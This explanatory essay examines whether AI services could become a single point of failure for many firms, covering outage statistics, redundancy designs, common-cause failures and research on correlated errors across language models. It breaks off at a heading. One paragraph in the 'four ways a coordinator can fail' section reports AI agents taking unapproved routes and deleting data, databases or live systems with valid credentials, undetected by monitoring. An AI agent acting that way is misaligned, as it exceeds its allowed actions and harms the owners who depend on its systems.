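# Can an AI system be kept from becoming the global economy's sole point of failure? Redundancy, monitors, human oversight and their limits

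## What a sole point of failure is, and how far AI has become one

A sole point of failure, which engineers usually call a single point of failure, is a component whose failure alone stops or corrupts a function that others depend on. For example, a hospital's only power line is one if the hospital has no generator. The standard remedy is redundancy, which means having more than one component that can do the same job. This matters for artificial intelligence because firms now give AI services work that other people depend on, such as scheduling deliveries, placing trades, writing software and answering customers. When many otherwise separate firms act on the decisions of one AI system, that system is a coordinator, and a fault in it can stop or mislead all of them at the same time.

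A component is a sole point of failure only in relation to a particular function. In 2023 criminals attacked the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, with ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. The attack disrupted the settlement of trades in US Treasury bonds. The bank had to meet its obligations through manual workarounds, reportedly including a courier who carried a USB stick across Manhattan. Elderson (2026), in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, a speech he gave as a European Central Bank executive board member, used the case to show that a bank can be unable to operate even though it has ample capital. The branch's computers were a sole point of failure for settling trades in the ordinary way. Whether they were also one for settling trades at all depends on how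 late a payment may arrive.

The harm from downtime depends partly on how long each outage lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that many firms use one AI service to assign cargo to ships, trucks and warehouses, and that it makes 10,000 assignments an hour but is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If the downtime were spread evenly, it would come to about 14 minutes a day, and a dock with an hour of assigned work in hand would hardly notice. If it came all at once, the service would be down for more than three and a half days and leave 876,000 assignments unmade. A gravel shipper might be able to wait that long, but a cold store full of fish could not. Availability is 99% in both cases, so customers cannot tell from a provider's promise of "99% uptime" whether they have a sole point of failure.

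### Four ways a coordinator can fail

A coordinator can stop working. If the scheduler went down, dispatchers would have no assignments and every customer would know within minutes, but they would see only the symptom. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an article on an engineering society's blog, points out that a failed prompt, a login loop, a rate-limit error and a stalled task may each have a different root cause. A customer whose screen freezes cannot tell whether to wait ten minutes or start calling truckers.

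An AI service can also disappear because its provider ends it or a government forbids it, as customers of the American developer Anthropic found when they lost access to its Fable and Mythos models. TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* points out that a policy decision on the other side of the world can have the same operational effect as a hack. Users notice a withdrawal as quickly as an outage, but recovery is different. After an outage, the provider's engineers work to restore the service, whereas a withdrawn system may be in perfect working order and its return may depend on a legal or political decision.

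A system can also fail silently, meaning that it keeps running but makes wrong decisions. Hardly any users notice this at once. Suppose 200 firms share the scheduler equally (another invented number). Its usual 50 wrong decisions an hour amount to one per firm every four hours. If a fault doubles the error rate, each firm gets one every two hours, which a dispatcher could easily blame on a bad morning. Across all 200 firms, the fault adds 1,200 wrong decisions a day, but nobody sees that total unless someone pools the firms' records.

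AI systems can fail silently without being attacked. Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, lists inaccurate predictions, biased automated decisions and model drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes from what the training data reflected) among the causes of loss in systems that nobody has compromised, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*.

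Finally, someone may hijack a coordinator, or it may act against its instructions without outside help. This has become a practical concern with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. An agent can finish a task by a route "nobody would have approved", according to ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* TechRadar's *How to build enterprise resilience in the face of growing AI risk* describes agents that deleted data, databases or live systems while using valid credentials issued by their owners. Conventional monitoring looks for intruders and odd logins, so it detected nothing unusual until the damage was done. Users soon notice a deleted database, but they may never notice a hijacked scheduler that sends one container in a thousand to a thief's warehouse, because each of those assignments would look normal.

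These differences determine which safeguards can work. A backup that starts when the scheduler stops responding would start after an outage or a withdrawal, but not while a running scheduler misrouted cargo because of an error or a hijacking.

### Where dependence can concentrate

An AI service is built in layers: chips, power, data centres, cloud computing, the model, and the application that a customer buys. Firms can come to depend on the same supplier at any layer.

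Chips show the clearest dominance by one company. Nvidia's share of the market for AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, fell from 85% in 2023 to an estimated 75% by 2026, according to J.P. Morgan figures in The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*. Even if Nvidia stopped shipping tomorrow, the chips already installed would keep working. The harm would build up over months as providers failed to add to or replace them.

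A blackout or a data-centre fire stops services within seconds, but only those running in the affected region or building. The harm therefore depends on whether the provider can run the same service somewhere else. Market share would be a poor measure of that.

Cloud companies rent out computing, storage and databases, and a fault in the software that directs their machines can spread to everything built on them. On 20 October 2025 Amazon's cloud, AWS, had a fault in the system that tells other computers where to find one of its databases. Americans filed more than 315,000 problem reports that day with Downdetector, a website that collects them. A fault at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, nine days later produced nearly 96,000 reports. IEEE ComSoc cites both as examples of cloud failures that spread to AI services.

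At the level of the model, the provider's supporting systems matter as much as the model itself. They handle logins, choose which version of the model answers, and allocate scarce capacity. Zahn (2026), in *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, used the companies' status pages to put ChatGPT's downtime at 8 hours and Claude's at 13 hours over the 90 days to 4 September 2026, or about 0.4% and 0.6% of the time. The 1% invented for the freight scheduler example is a little high but of the right order of magnitude.

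The application can mislead buyers because it is the layer they see. Two freight products with different names, prices and salespeople may use the same model on the same cloud.

A service that needs several components at once is usually down more often than any one of them. Suppose the scheduler needs power, a data centre, a cloud, a model and an application, that each works 99.8% of the time, and that they fail independently (all invented for illustration). The chance that all five work at once is 0.998⁵, or about 99.0%, so the service is down about 1% of the time. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, the company whose Downdetector data appear above, makes this point in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026). He calls AI "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone" because customers inherit the AI provider's risk as well as the cloud's. The arithmetic supports his claim about depth, but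 it doesn't measure how many firms would fail with the service.

### Concentration risk and correlation risk

That number depends on what the firms have in common, which need not be a supplier. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report that Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, centres on this point and distinguishes two ways AI losses could spread from firm to firm.

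Concentration risk arises when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers, models or infrastructure, so that one interruption affects them all. Correlation risk arises when separate systems respond or fail in the same way because they use similar data, assumptions, designs or decision logic, even if they share no supplier and there is no outage. For example, two rival freight schedulers that rent from the same cloud carry concentration risk. Schedulers with different clouds and models still carry correlation risk if both were trained on ten years of shipping records in which a certain port never closed, because both may keep sending ships there during a strike.

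The second mechanism is harder to see while it operates. Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026) explains that there may be no single malfunction to reveal the link, and a pattern may emerge only through claims, complaints, regulators' interventions or lawsuits at otherwise unrelated organisations. This is another silent failure, but across several systems. Insurers have good reason to worry about it, because spreading risk over many customers works only if their losses are largely independent.

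The report rests on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich's own executives and 14 with outside specialists. Zurich commissioned the work, according to Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken*. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the researchers measured neither how often systemic AI failures happen nor what they cost. Interviews are a reasonable way to collect mechanisms that experienced people fear, but they cannot show how strongly the errors of different AI systems coincide, which determines whether buying from two suppliers is worth the money.

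The press accounts differ on whether using several AI suppliers protects a firm. Moneycab reports the claim that diversification gives a false sense of security, because different AI products mostly use similar data and designs. Business Quarter says more cautiously that several suppliers can protect a firm against some failures of any one of them, but may still leave it exposed to faults they share. Fifty interviews can support only the more cautious claim.

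The distinction is not new either. ECB (2024), in the central bank's *Financial Stability Review*, named both concentrated AI suppliers and a potential for more herding and market correlation as dangers of widespread AI use in finance. Official oversight has so far focused mainly on suppliers. The UK, for example, has a regime for critical third parties, which Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes as direct oversight of providers whose disruption could affect multiple financial institutions.

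### How much disruption there has been

No single AI system comes close to running the world economy. Several companies compete to supply the leading models, and their failures do not always have a common cause. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had interruptions within a few hours on 3 September 2026, but Tauschek reports in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that there was no public evidence of one shared cause. Still, enough people now rely on these services that their failures show up in public data.

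The most detailed count comes from Ookla, which analysed about 3.7 million American Downdetector problem reports on four AI services and two cloud services over 471 days, from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. It defined a "high-signal disruption day" as a day on which a service drew more than ten times its median daily number of reports for the whole period. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the four AI services together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini seven, Microsoft Copilot three and ChatGPT two. Four services over 90 days make 360 service-days, so the share with a disruption rose from under 2% to about 14% in a year.

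Downdetector counts user complaints, which increase as a service gains users even if it fails exactly as often as before, so this doesn't show an eightfold fall in reliability. The definition makes the problem worse for a product that grew quickly. Claude drew almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 of the 471 days, which lowers its median and makes ten times that median easy to reach once it has more users. In March 2026 Claude averaged 2,830 reports a day, three times its February level, and some of that rise must come from new customers.

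The same measure understates ChatGPT's disruptions, because ChatGPT draws so many complaints on a normal day that only an enormous spike registers. It had only two disruption days in that quarter, yet it accounts for four of the five AI days with the most reports in the data, including roughly 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025. Claude looks worst by number of disruption days, while ChatGPT looks worst by number of people complaining on a single day. The size of the spike is more useful for assessing a sole point of failure, since it reflects how many users one fault reached. Neither measure would detect a silent failure, because people do not report an outage when the service appears to work.

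A count by the software company StackGen is consistent with Ookla's and has a similar weakness. TechRadar reports that StackGen examined nearly 178,000 public technology incidents and found that AI-related ones now make up more than one in ten reported outages, about six times the rate in 2023. AI was in far fewer products in 2023, so its share of outages would have risen even if each product had stayed equally reliable.

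These interruptions could become more serious as businesses move from AI assistants to agents. ITPro reports that 65% of businesses already use autonomous AI agents, and cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a third of enterprise software will include agentic AI by 2028, up from 1% in 2024. ITPro gives no source for the 65%, and "use" may mean anything from one team's trial to a warehouse that cannot ship without the agent. Business Quarter makes a more useful distinction between systems that produce information for a person to review and those with authority to start transactions or change business records. An employee can write an email herself if a chatbot goes down, but if an agent that places orders fails, someone must find out which orders it has already placed before taking over.

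## How backup systems work, and how a shared cause defeats them

A machine that takes over from a failed one, like a person taking over a job, needs to know what has already been done. Engineers arrange redundancy in two main ways. In a standby design, one component does the work while another waits to replace it. In a voting design, several components do the same work at once and the system uses the majority's answer. Both designs protect against a component that stops, but voting can also protect against one that keeps running and gives wrong answers.

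### Standby

In a standby design for the hypothetical freight scheduler, the primary copy might assign cargo and write each assignment to records that the backup can read. Every few seconds it would send a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is running. When several heartbeats in a row fail to arrive, a detector assumes the primary has failed, sends new requests to the backup, and cuts the primary off so that the two copies cannot book the same truck twice. Engineers call this switch failover. If the detector waits 30 seconds, about 83 assignments pile up at the invented rate of 10,000 an hour. A shorter wait would leave fewer assignments waiting but cause more needless failovers when the primary was only slow.

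Suppose each copy is down a fraction p of the time and the copies fail independently. The chance that all n copies are down at once is pⁿ. As an illustration, if p is 0.01, one copy is down for about 88 hours a year. Two copies are down together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or about 0.9 hours a year, and three for about 32 seconds.

The formula assumes that the detector and the switch always work. If failover went wrong in one outage out of 20 (also an invented figure), a system with two copies would leave customers without a scheduler for about 5.2 hours a year, and the switch would cause most of that downtime.

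### Voting

To catch wrong answers, an engineer can give three components the same input and have a simple device, the voter, compare what comes out. If at least two agree, the voter passes on their answer. Suppose each component is wrong a fraction p of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two components are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

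3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 0.1, this gives 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so three components that are each wrong 10% of the time produce a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. Voting helps only if each component is right more often than not. At p = 0.5 the vote is no better than a single component, and at p = 0.6 the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

Voting gives up some availability in return. A two-out-of-three vote needs two working copies, so three freight schedulers that were each down 1% of the time would fail to produce a majority for about 2.6 hours a year, compared with 0.9 hours for a plain standby pair. The voter is also a single component, so designers usually keep it simple enough to test thoroughly.

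### Components that give different answers to different listeners

A trusted voter can settle a disagreement among three components. In systems without one, the components must reach agreement by sending each other messages. A faulty component can then do more damage, because it can send conflicting messages to different parts of the system. A broken scheduler might send the port notice that a container is leaving by ship and send a trucking firm an order to collect the same container.

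A Byzantine fault is one in which a component sends false or inconsistent answers. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger and must agree on whether to attack, although some of them may be traitors. They showed that agreement despite f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals, which means four for one traitor and seven for two.

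Three generals are too few because the honest ones cannot tell who is lying. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from his commander, while the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him "retreat". Either the commander gave two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases. With four generals, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each honest lieutenant still has two true values out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants hold the same set of values and so reach the same decision.

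The proof that four are enough assumes that every message arrives unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. If the generals can sign messages with signatures nobody can forge, the 3f + 1 limit disappears and the method works with any number of traitors. The method still guarantees only agreement, and the agreed value can be wrong. As Lamport and colleagues point out, if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, the most their method can do is make every processor use that same value.

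Majority voting also assumes that healthy components give identical outputs. This can fail even with simple machines, since two working processors that read a clock as it ticks over may report different times. The problem is much larger for AI systems. Three language models asked to write to a customer about a delayed shipment will produce three different letters. All three may be fine, but a voter that compares the text will find no majority.

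Plans are harder still to vote on, because voting on each part separately can produce a plan that none of the systems proposed. Suppose a ship has room for two of three containers, A, B and C. One scheduler loads A and B, another B and C, and the third A and C. Each container gets two votes out of three, so voting on each container separately loads all three, which is one more than the ship can carry.

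A firm can get around this by voting on narrow questions, such as whether a shipment needs a customs form, or by asking another model whether two answers mean the same thing, though that model is one more component that can be wrong.

The 3f + 1 rule also does not specify how likely more than f components are to fail. Four copies of one program satisfy the rule for f = 1, but if a single bug makes all four give the same false answer, four components have failed and the guarantee no longer applies.

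### The beta-factor model

A common-cause failure occurs when a single cause makes several components fail at once. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to an American reactor safety study of 1975 and credits the nuclear industry with leading the field since. Nuclear engineers had good reason to study these failures because their plants rely heavily on duplicate pumps, valves and generators.

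The simplest way to put shared causes into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. It splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that hit every copy at once, and the remaining 1 − β comes from causes that hit one copy at a time. For n copies, the chance that all are down is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Extra copies shrink only the term on the right. The term on the left, βp, stays the same however many copies the owner buys.

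For the freight scheduler, let β be 0.1, so one-tenth of each copy's downtime comes from something that takes down every copy, such as a faulty update or a failed login service. All the figures below are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Copies | Hours down per year if copies fail independently | Hours down per year if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.6 | 87.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.009 (32 seconds) | 8.8 |

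The second copy is still well worth having, because it removes 78 hours of downtime a year, but a third would remove only about 42 minutes more. If the owner instead kept two copies and halved β, perhaps by installing updates on one copy a day before the other, downtime would fall from 9.5 hours to about 5.2. Once a system has one backup, finding and removing what the copies share usually helps more than adding another copy.

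PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in a software vendor's manual, describes the beta factor model as the most basic of its kind, because it assumes that a common cause always disables every component in the group. In practice, a flood might disable only two of three pumps. More detailed models assign separate probabilities to causes that disable two components, three components and so on.

Those probabilities have to come from records. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* says that the laboratory's researchers search American nuclear plants' failure reports for events with a shared cause, and that their 2020 update used the most recent 15 years of data. Estimating β for a pair of AI services would likewise require a long record of which outages hit both. A provider that quotes pⁿ without such a record is in effect assuming that β is zero.

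### The air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

The UK's flight-planning system had a backup with a separate power supply, data feed and equipment room. On one of the busiest travel days of the year, a single flight plan stopped the primary and the backup in about 20 seconds. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator. NATS (En Route), or NERL, is the company that controls aircraft over the UK.

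The flight was from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, and its plan complied with the international rules. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, first added extra waypoints (named points along the route), as it normally does. NERL's software then looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point but rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

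As its designers intended, the primary system raised a critical error and disconnected itself so that corrupt data could not reach the controllers. The backup took over at once, received the same flight plan, went through the same steps and disconnected itself too.

Restarting the system did not help. The message queue that fed it had no way to drop a plan after repeated failures, so each time engineers restored the connection, the queue sent the same plan and the software shut down again. More than four hours passed before NERL asked the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, for help. Frequentis Comsoft's engineers estimate they found the solution within 30 minutes.

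Until then, staff had to type in flight data by hand. The automated system normally processed 700 to 800 plans an hour in busy periods and about 900 at peak, while staff could enter about 60 by hand. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed and route, so staff used most of their typing capacity to correct the records of aircraft already in the air. From 11:00, NERL and Eurocontrol limited traffic to 360 flights an hour. They cut the limit to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00, and lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. The panel found no report of a safety incident caused directly by the failure. But the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, some of them for days, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

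The backup failed because it ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NERL and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures and broken connections, and its separate room and power supply made sense for those. In the beta-factor model, β was small for a burnt-out power supply and equal to 1 for a fault in the program's logic.

Any flight plan that stopped the primary system in this way was certain to stop the backup as well. The software had processed more than 15 million plans without meeting this combination of circumstances. If the chance of failure was about one in 15 million per plan, a calculation that wrongly treated the two systems as independent would have predicted that only one plan in 225 trillion would stop both.

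A backup running different software might have avoided the failure. NERL's design document required the system to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer's programmers missed the requirement when they wrote the code, and another team might have caught it. NERL already used different software in its radio and radar systems, but it told the panel that the main obstacle to doing so more widely was the cost of developing, integrating and checking a second program. Neither NERL nor the manufacturer knew of an air traffic provider that did so for flight plans.

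A simpler precaution would have been to keep the backup from processing an input that had just stopped the primary. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, agreed with hindsight that the designers should have prevented this. It also explained that the system had no way to skip a faulty plan because a lost message might corrupt later updates to the same flight. NERL defended the shutdown, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many were. After long discussions with NERL, the panel still concluded that the system should have been able to set the plan aside. The panel's position seems right for a coordinator that handles thousands of separate requests an hour, because little is lost by holding one strange booking for human review if it turns out to be harmless.

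### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Identical programs share every bug, so one remedy is to write different ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, all N run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. If the teams make different mistakes, the formulas for independent failures would apply, and three ordinary programs could outperform one very expensive one.

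Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment. The researchers gave everyone the same function for comparing decimal numbers, because in an earlier experiment harmless rounding differences had looked like failures.

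They then ran all 27 programs on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, at the individual rates given in the paper, we would expect about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

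The common faults that the researchers first examined all affected programs from both universities, so they were not a product of one university's teaching. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but fails when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer considered an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Intelligent people make such errors independently, so having programmers work separately does not prevent them.

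The experiment was limited to one problem, short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and students who mostly had little professional experience. However, the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. After strong attacks from supporters of N-version programming, Knight and Leveson published a rebuttal, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some critics of misstating what they had done. In the original study, they rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for this one application, and warned that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the standard formula predicts.

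### Some inputs are hard for everyone

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA technical memorandum, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already explained why programs can fail together even if they are written separately. They considered every program that competent programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would get input x wrong. θ is near zero for easy inputs and higher for hard ones.

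The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ over all the inputs that users send. Two randomly chosen programs fail together with a chance equal to the average of θ², which is always

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The independence formula multiplies the two failure rates, which gives only the term on the left. The variance measures how much the inputs differ in difficulty. It is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens in real work.

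Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a freight scheduler handles 10,000 bookings an hour. 99% are routine, and any scheduler gets 0.1% of those wrong. The other 1% are awkward, perhaps because a port has just closed, and any scheduler gets 40% of those wrong. Each scheduler then makes about 50 errors an hour. If errors were independent, two schedulers would both be wrong on the same booking about once every four hours. Because the same bookings are hard for both, this happens about 16 times an hour. With three schedulers and a majority vote, independence predicts less than one wrong majority an hour, but the actual figure is about 35, so tripling the computing only cuts errors from 50 an hour to 35. This counts every case in which at least two schedulers are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

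In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of all programs to fail. Even so, the system needs 17 versions to reach a failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. If some inputs cause more than half of all programs to fail, adding versions can make the system less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to produce a wrong majority on those inputs. In another of their examples, reliability peaks at seven versions. They chose these difficulty patterns for illustration and had no measurements of real ones, so the examples don't establish what is typical.

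### When different versions are still worth having

Failures that are not independent can still be rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, used Knight and Leveson's data on student-written programs to compare the average single program with the average two-out-of-three voting system made from the same programs. The voting system failed 19 times less often. Independent failures would have implied an improvement of several hundred times, so shared mistakes removed most of the theoretical gain, but the remaining improvement was still large.

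It is harder to tell whether several versions are more reliable than a single program on which one team spends the same money. The software researcher Les Hatton argued in 1997 that several ordinary versions would be more reliable than one excellent version, and that their advantage would grow as quality improved. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this in Knight and Leveson's results. When they left out the worst programs to imitate a better development process, the advantage of voting fluctuated but tended to rise. In an experiment with 20 other programs, the voting system failed between about 2 and 64 times less often than a single program under six simulated conditions, but the advantage tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable. Different versions usually help, but a buyer cannot know in advance by how much.

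In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can show that versions fail independently at the low failure rates life-critical software must achieve. Failures at those rates are so rare that nobody could run the tests for long enough.

Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, so N-version programming was used mostly in safety-critical engineering. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. The extra versions are useful only to the extent that the models writing them make different mistakes, which has to be measured separately.

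### How aviation and nuclear engineers use difference

Aviation and nuclear engineers deliberately choose how their backups differ, with particular shared causes in mind. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one pattern of vibration damaged all three parts of a triply redundant system. Getting the parts from three different suppliers would not have helped if they all still shook at the same frequency.

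The Airbus A310 airliner used different programs on separate processors to control its slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that give a wing more lift at low speed. The system compared the two outputs continuously and disconnected itself if they differed by more than a set amount for too long. With only two programs, there was no majority to show which one was wrong, but the system could safely disconnect because the crew had procedures for landing without it. Swedish railway engineers took the same approach around Gothenburg, where two programs controlled points and signals, and any disagreement turned the signals red.

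Nuclear engineers go further and use backups that work on different physical principles. A reactor normally shuts down when control rods enter its core and absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. Boiling-water reactors also have a separate system that can pump in a boron solution, which absorbs neutrons too. A bent channel that jams the rods does not stop this system from working. Both systems can still fail from a shared cause, such as an operator who misreads the situation and starts neither, but they share far fewer causes of failure than two sets of identical rods would.

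In all these cases the system has a safe state to fall back on when its parts disagree, so two different versions can be enough: the train stops, the reactor shuts down, or the pilot lands without flaps. A freight scheduler could copy the design by leaving a container on the dock whenever two different models disagreed about it. That would be reasonable for gravel, which can wait, but fish would spoil. Someone would also have to decide what to do with the containers left behind. If the models disagreed on 5% of bookings, which is an invented but modest figure, 500 containers an hour would be waiting for a decision.

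## Whether different AI models fail independently

A dispatcher who compares two models' answers can detect an error when they assign a container to different ships, because at least one must be wrong, but not when both assign it to the same wrong ship. The value of a second model therefore depends on how often the two have correlated errors, meaning errors that different models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

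### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still made some of the same mistakes. AI models have more in common than those students did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three reasons models may make the same mistakes. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a falsehood repeated on thousands of web pages can reach all of them. They then adjust the models using people's ratings of the answers, which may reward similar habits. And the leading language models are all transformers, a type of neural network. Spiro did not test these causes separately.

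Developers also sometimes train a model on text that another company's model generated, which can pass on that model's errors. Finally, some cases are hard for every model, a problem Eckhardt and Lee described in programs.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems trained on the same data gave individuals more uniform outcomes. The results were mixed for systems that shared a foundation model, a large general model that firms adapt to their own tasks.

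*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. But some of these questions were flawed, so some of the agreement came from the test rather than a shared weakness in the models.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors across more than 350 models. It used two leaderboards, which are public rankings of models tested on the same questions. The one from the company HuggingFace had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042. The researchers also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for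 comparison.

"Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, the average across pairs of models was 60%. Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

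The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens, and it isn't a correlation coefficient. The chance figure of a third also assumes that each wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong answer, 20% choose another and 10% choose the third. Two models that erred independently would then agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of the time. Questions with one especially attractive wrong answer could therefore account for part of the gap between a third and 60%.

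Only the résumé test produced a true correlation, which was about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. The researchers defined an error as the model's rating minus the human's, so a careless human rating would make both models look wrong in the same direction and raise the correlation.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for those factors. Their regression for Helm implies that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five percentage points. A buyer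 who pairs the two best models gets fewer errors from each, but a larger share of the remaining errors may coincide.

Models from different companies may not fail independently either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of Helm's questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

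*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including the much newer GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong, it measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, correcting for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, groups of pairs averaged between about 0.09 and 0.17. Shared errors therefore remain after a stricter correction for chance. These figures are not comparable with the 60%, because they also count cases in which only one model was wrong.

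Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs would share fewer errors. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and ran a file-compression program on the answers. If two models' texts compress well together, they share patterns of wording. The most similar group of pairs by this measure had an average shared-error score of 0.167, and the most different group 0.086. Grouping pairs by the meaning of their answers made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 for the most similar group and 0.139 for the most different. The link with compression was modest but ran in the same direction on all ten sets of questions. Compression can therefore help shortlist candidates for a second model, but it can't replace a direct test of shared errors.

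### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or very similar ones. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that estimates of monoculture depend heavily on what the researcher counts as independent. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, so this is partly a criticism of his own work.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Once they allowed for difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. On this view, two models can look alike simply because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong.

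But the method has to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, they appeared to err almost independently, because the method treated any question they all got wrong as hard. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. A monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when nearly every model in the data belongs to it. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was correct for Helm. On HuggingFace, they found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to which subjects the models were good at, and concluded that some monoculture was present.

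If a port closure confuses both of a freight firm's AI schedulers, the container goes to the wrong place whether they failed because of similar training or because the problem was hard. The cause matters more when the firm chooses a remedy. A model with different training may correct a shared flaw, but a case that is hard for every model needs another kind of check, such as a phone call to the port.

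### The effective number of independent models

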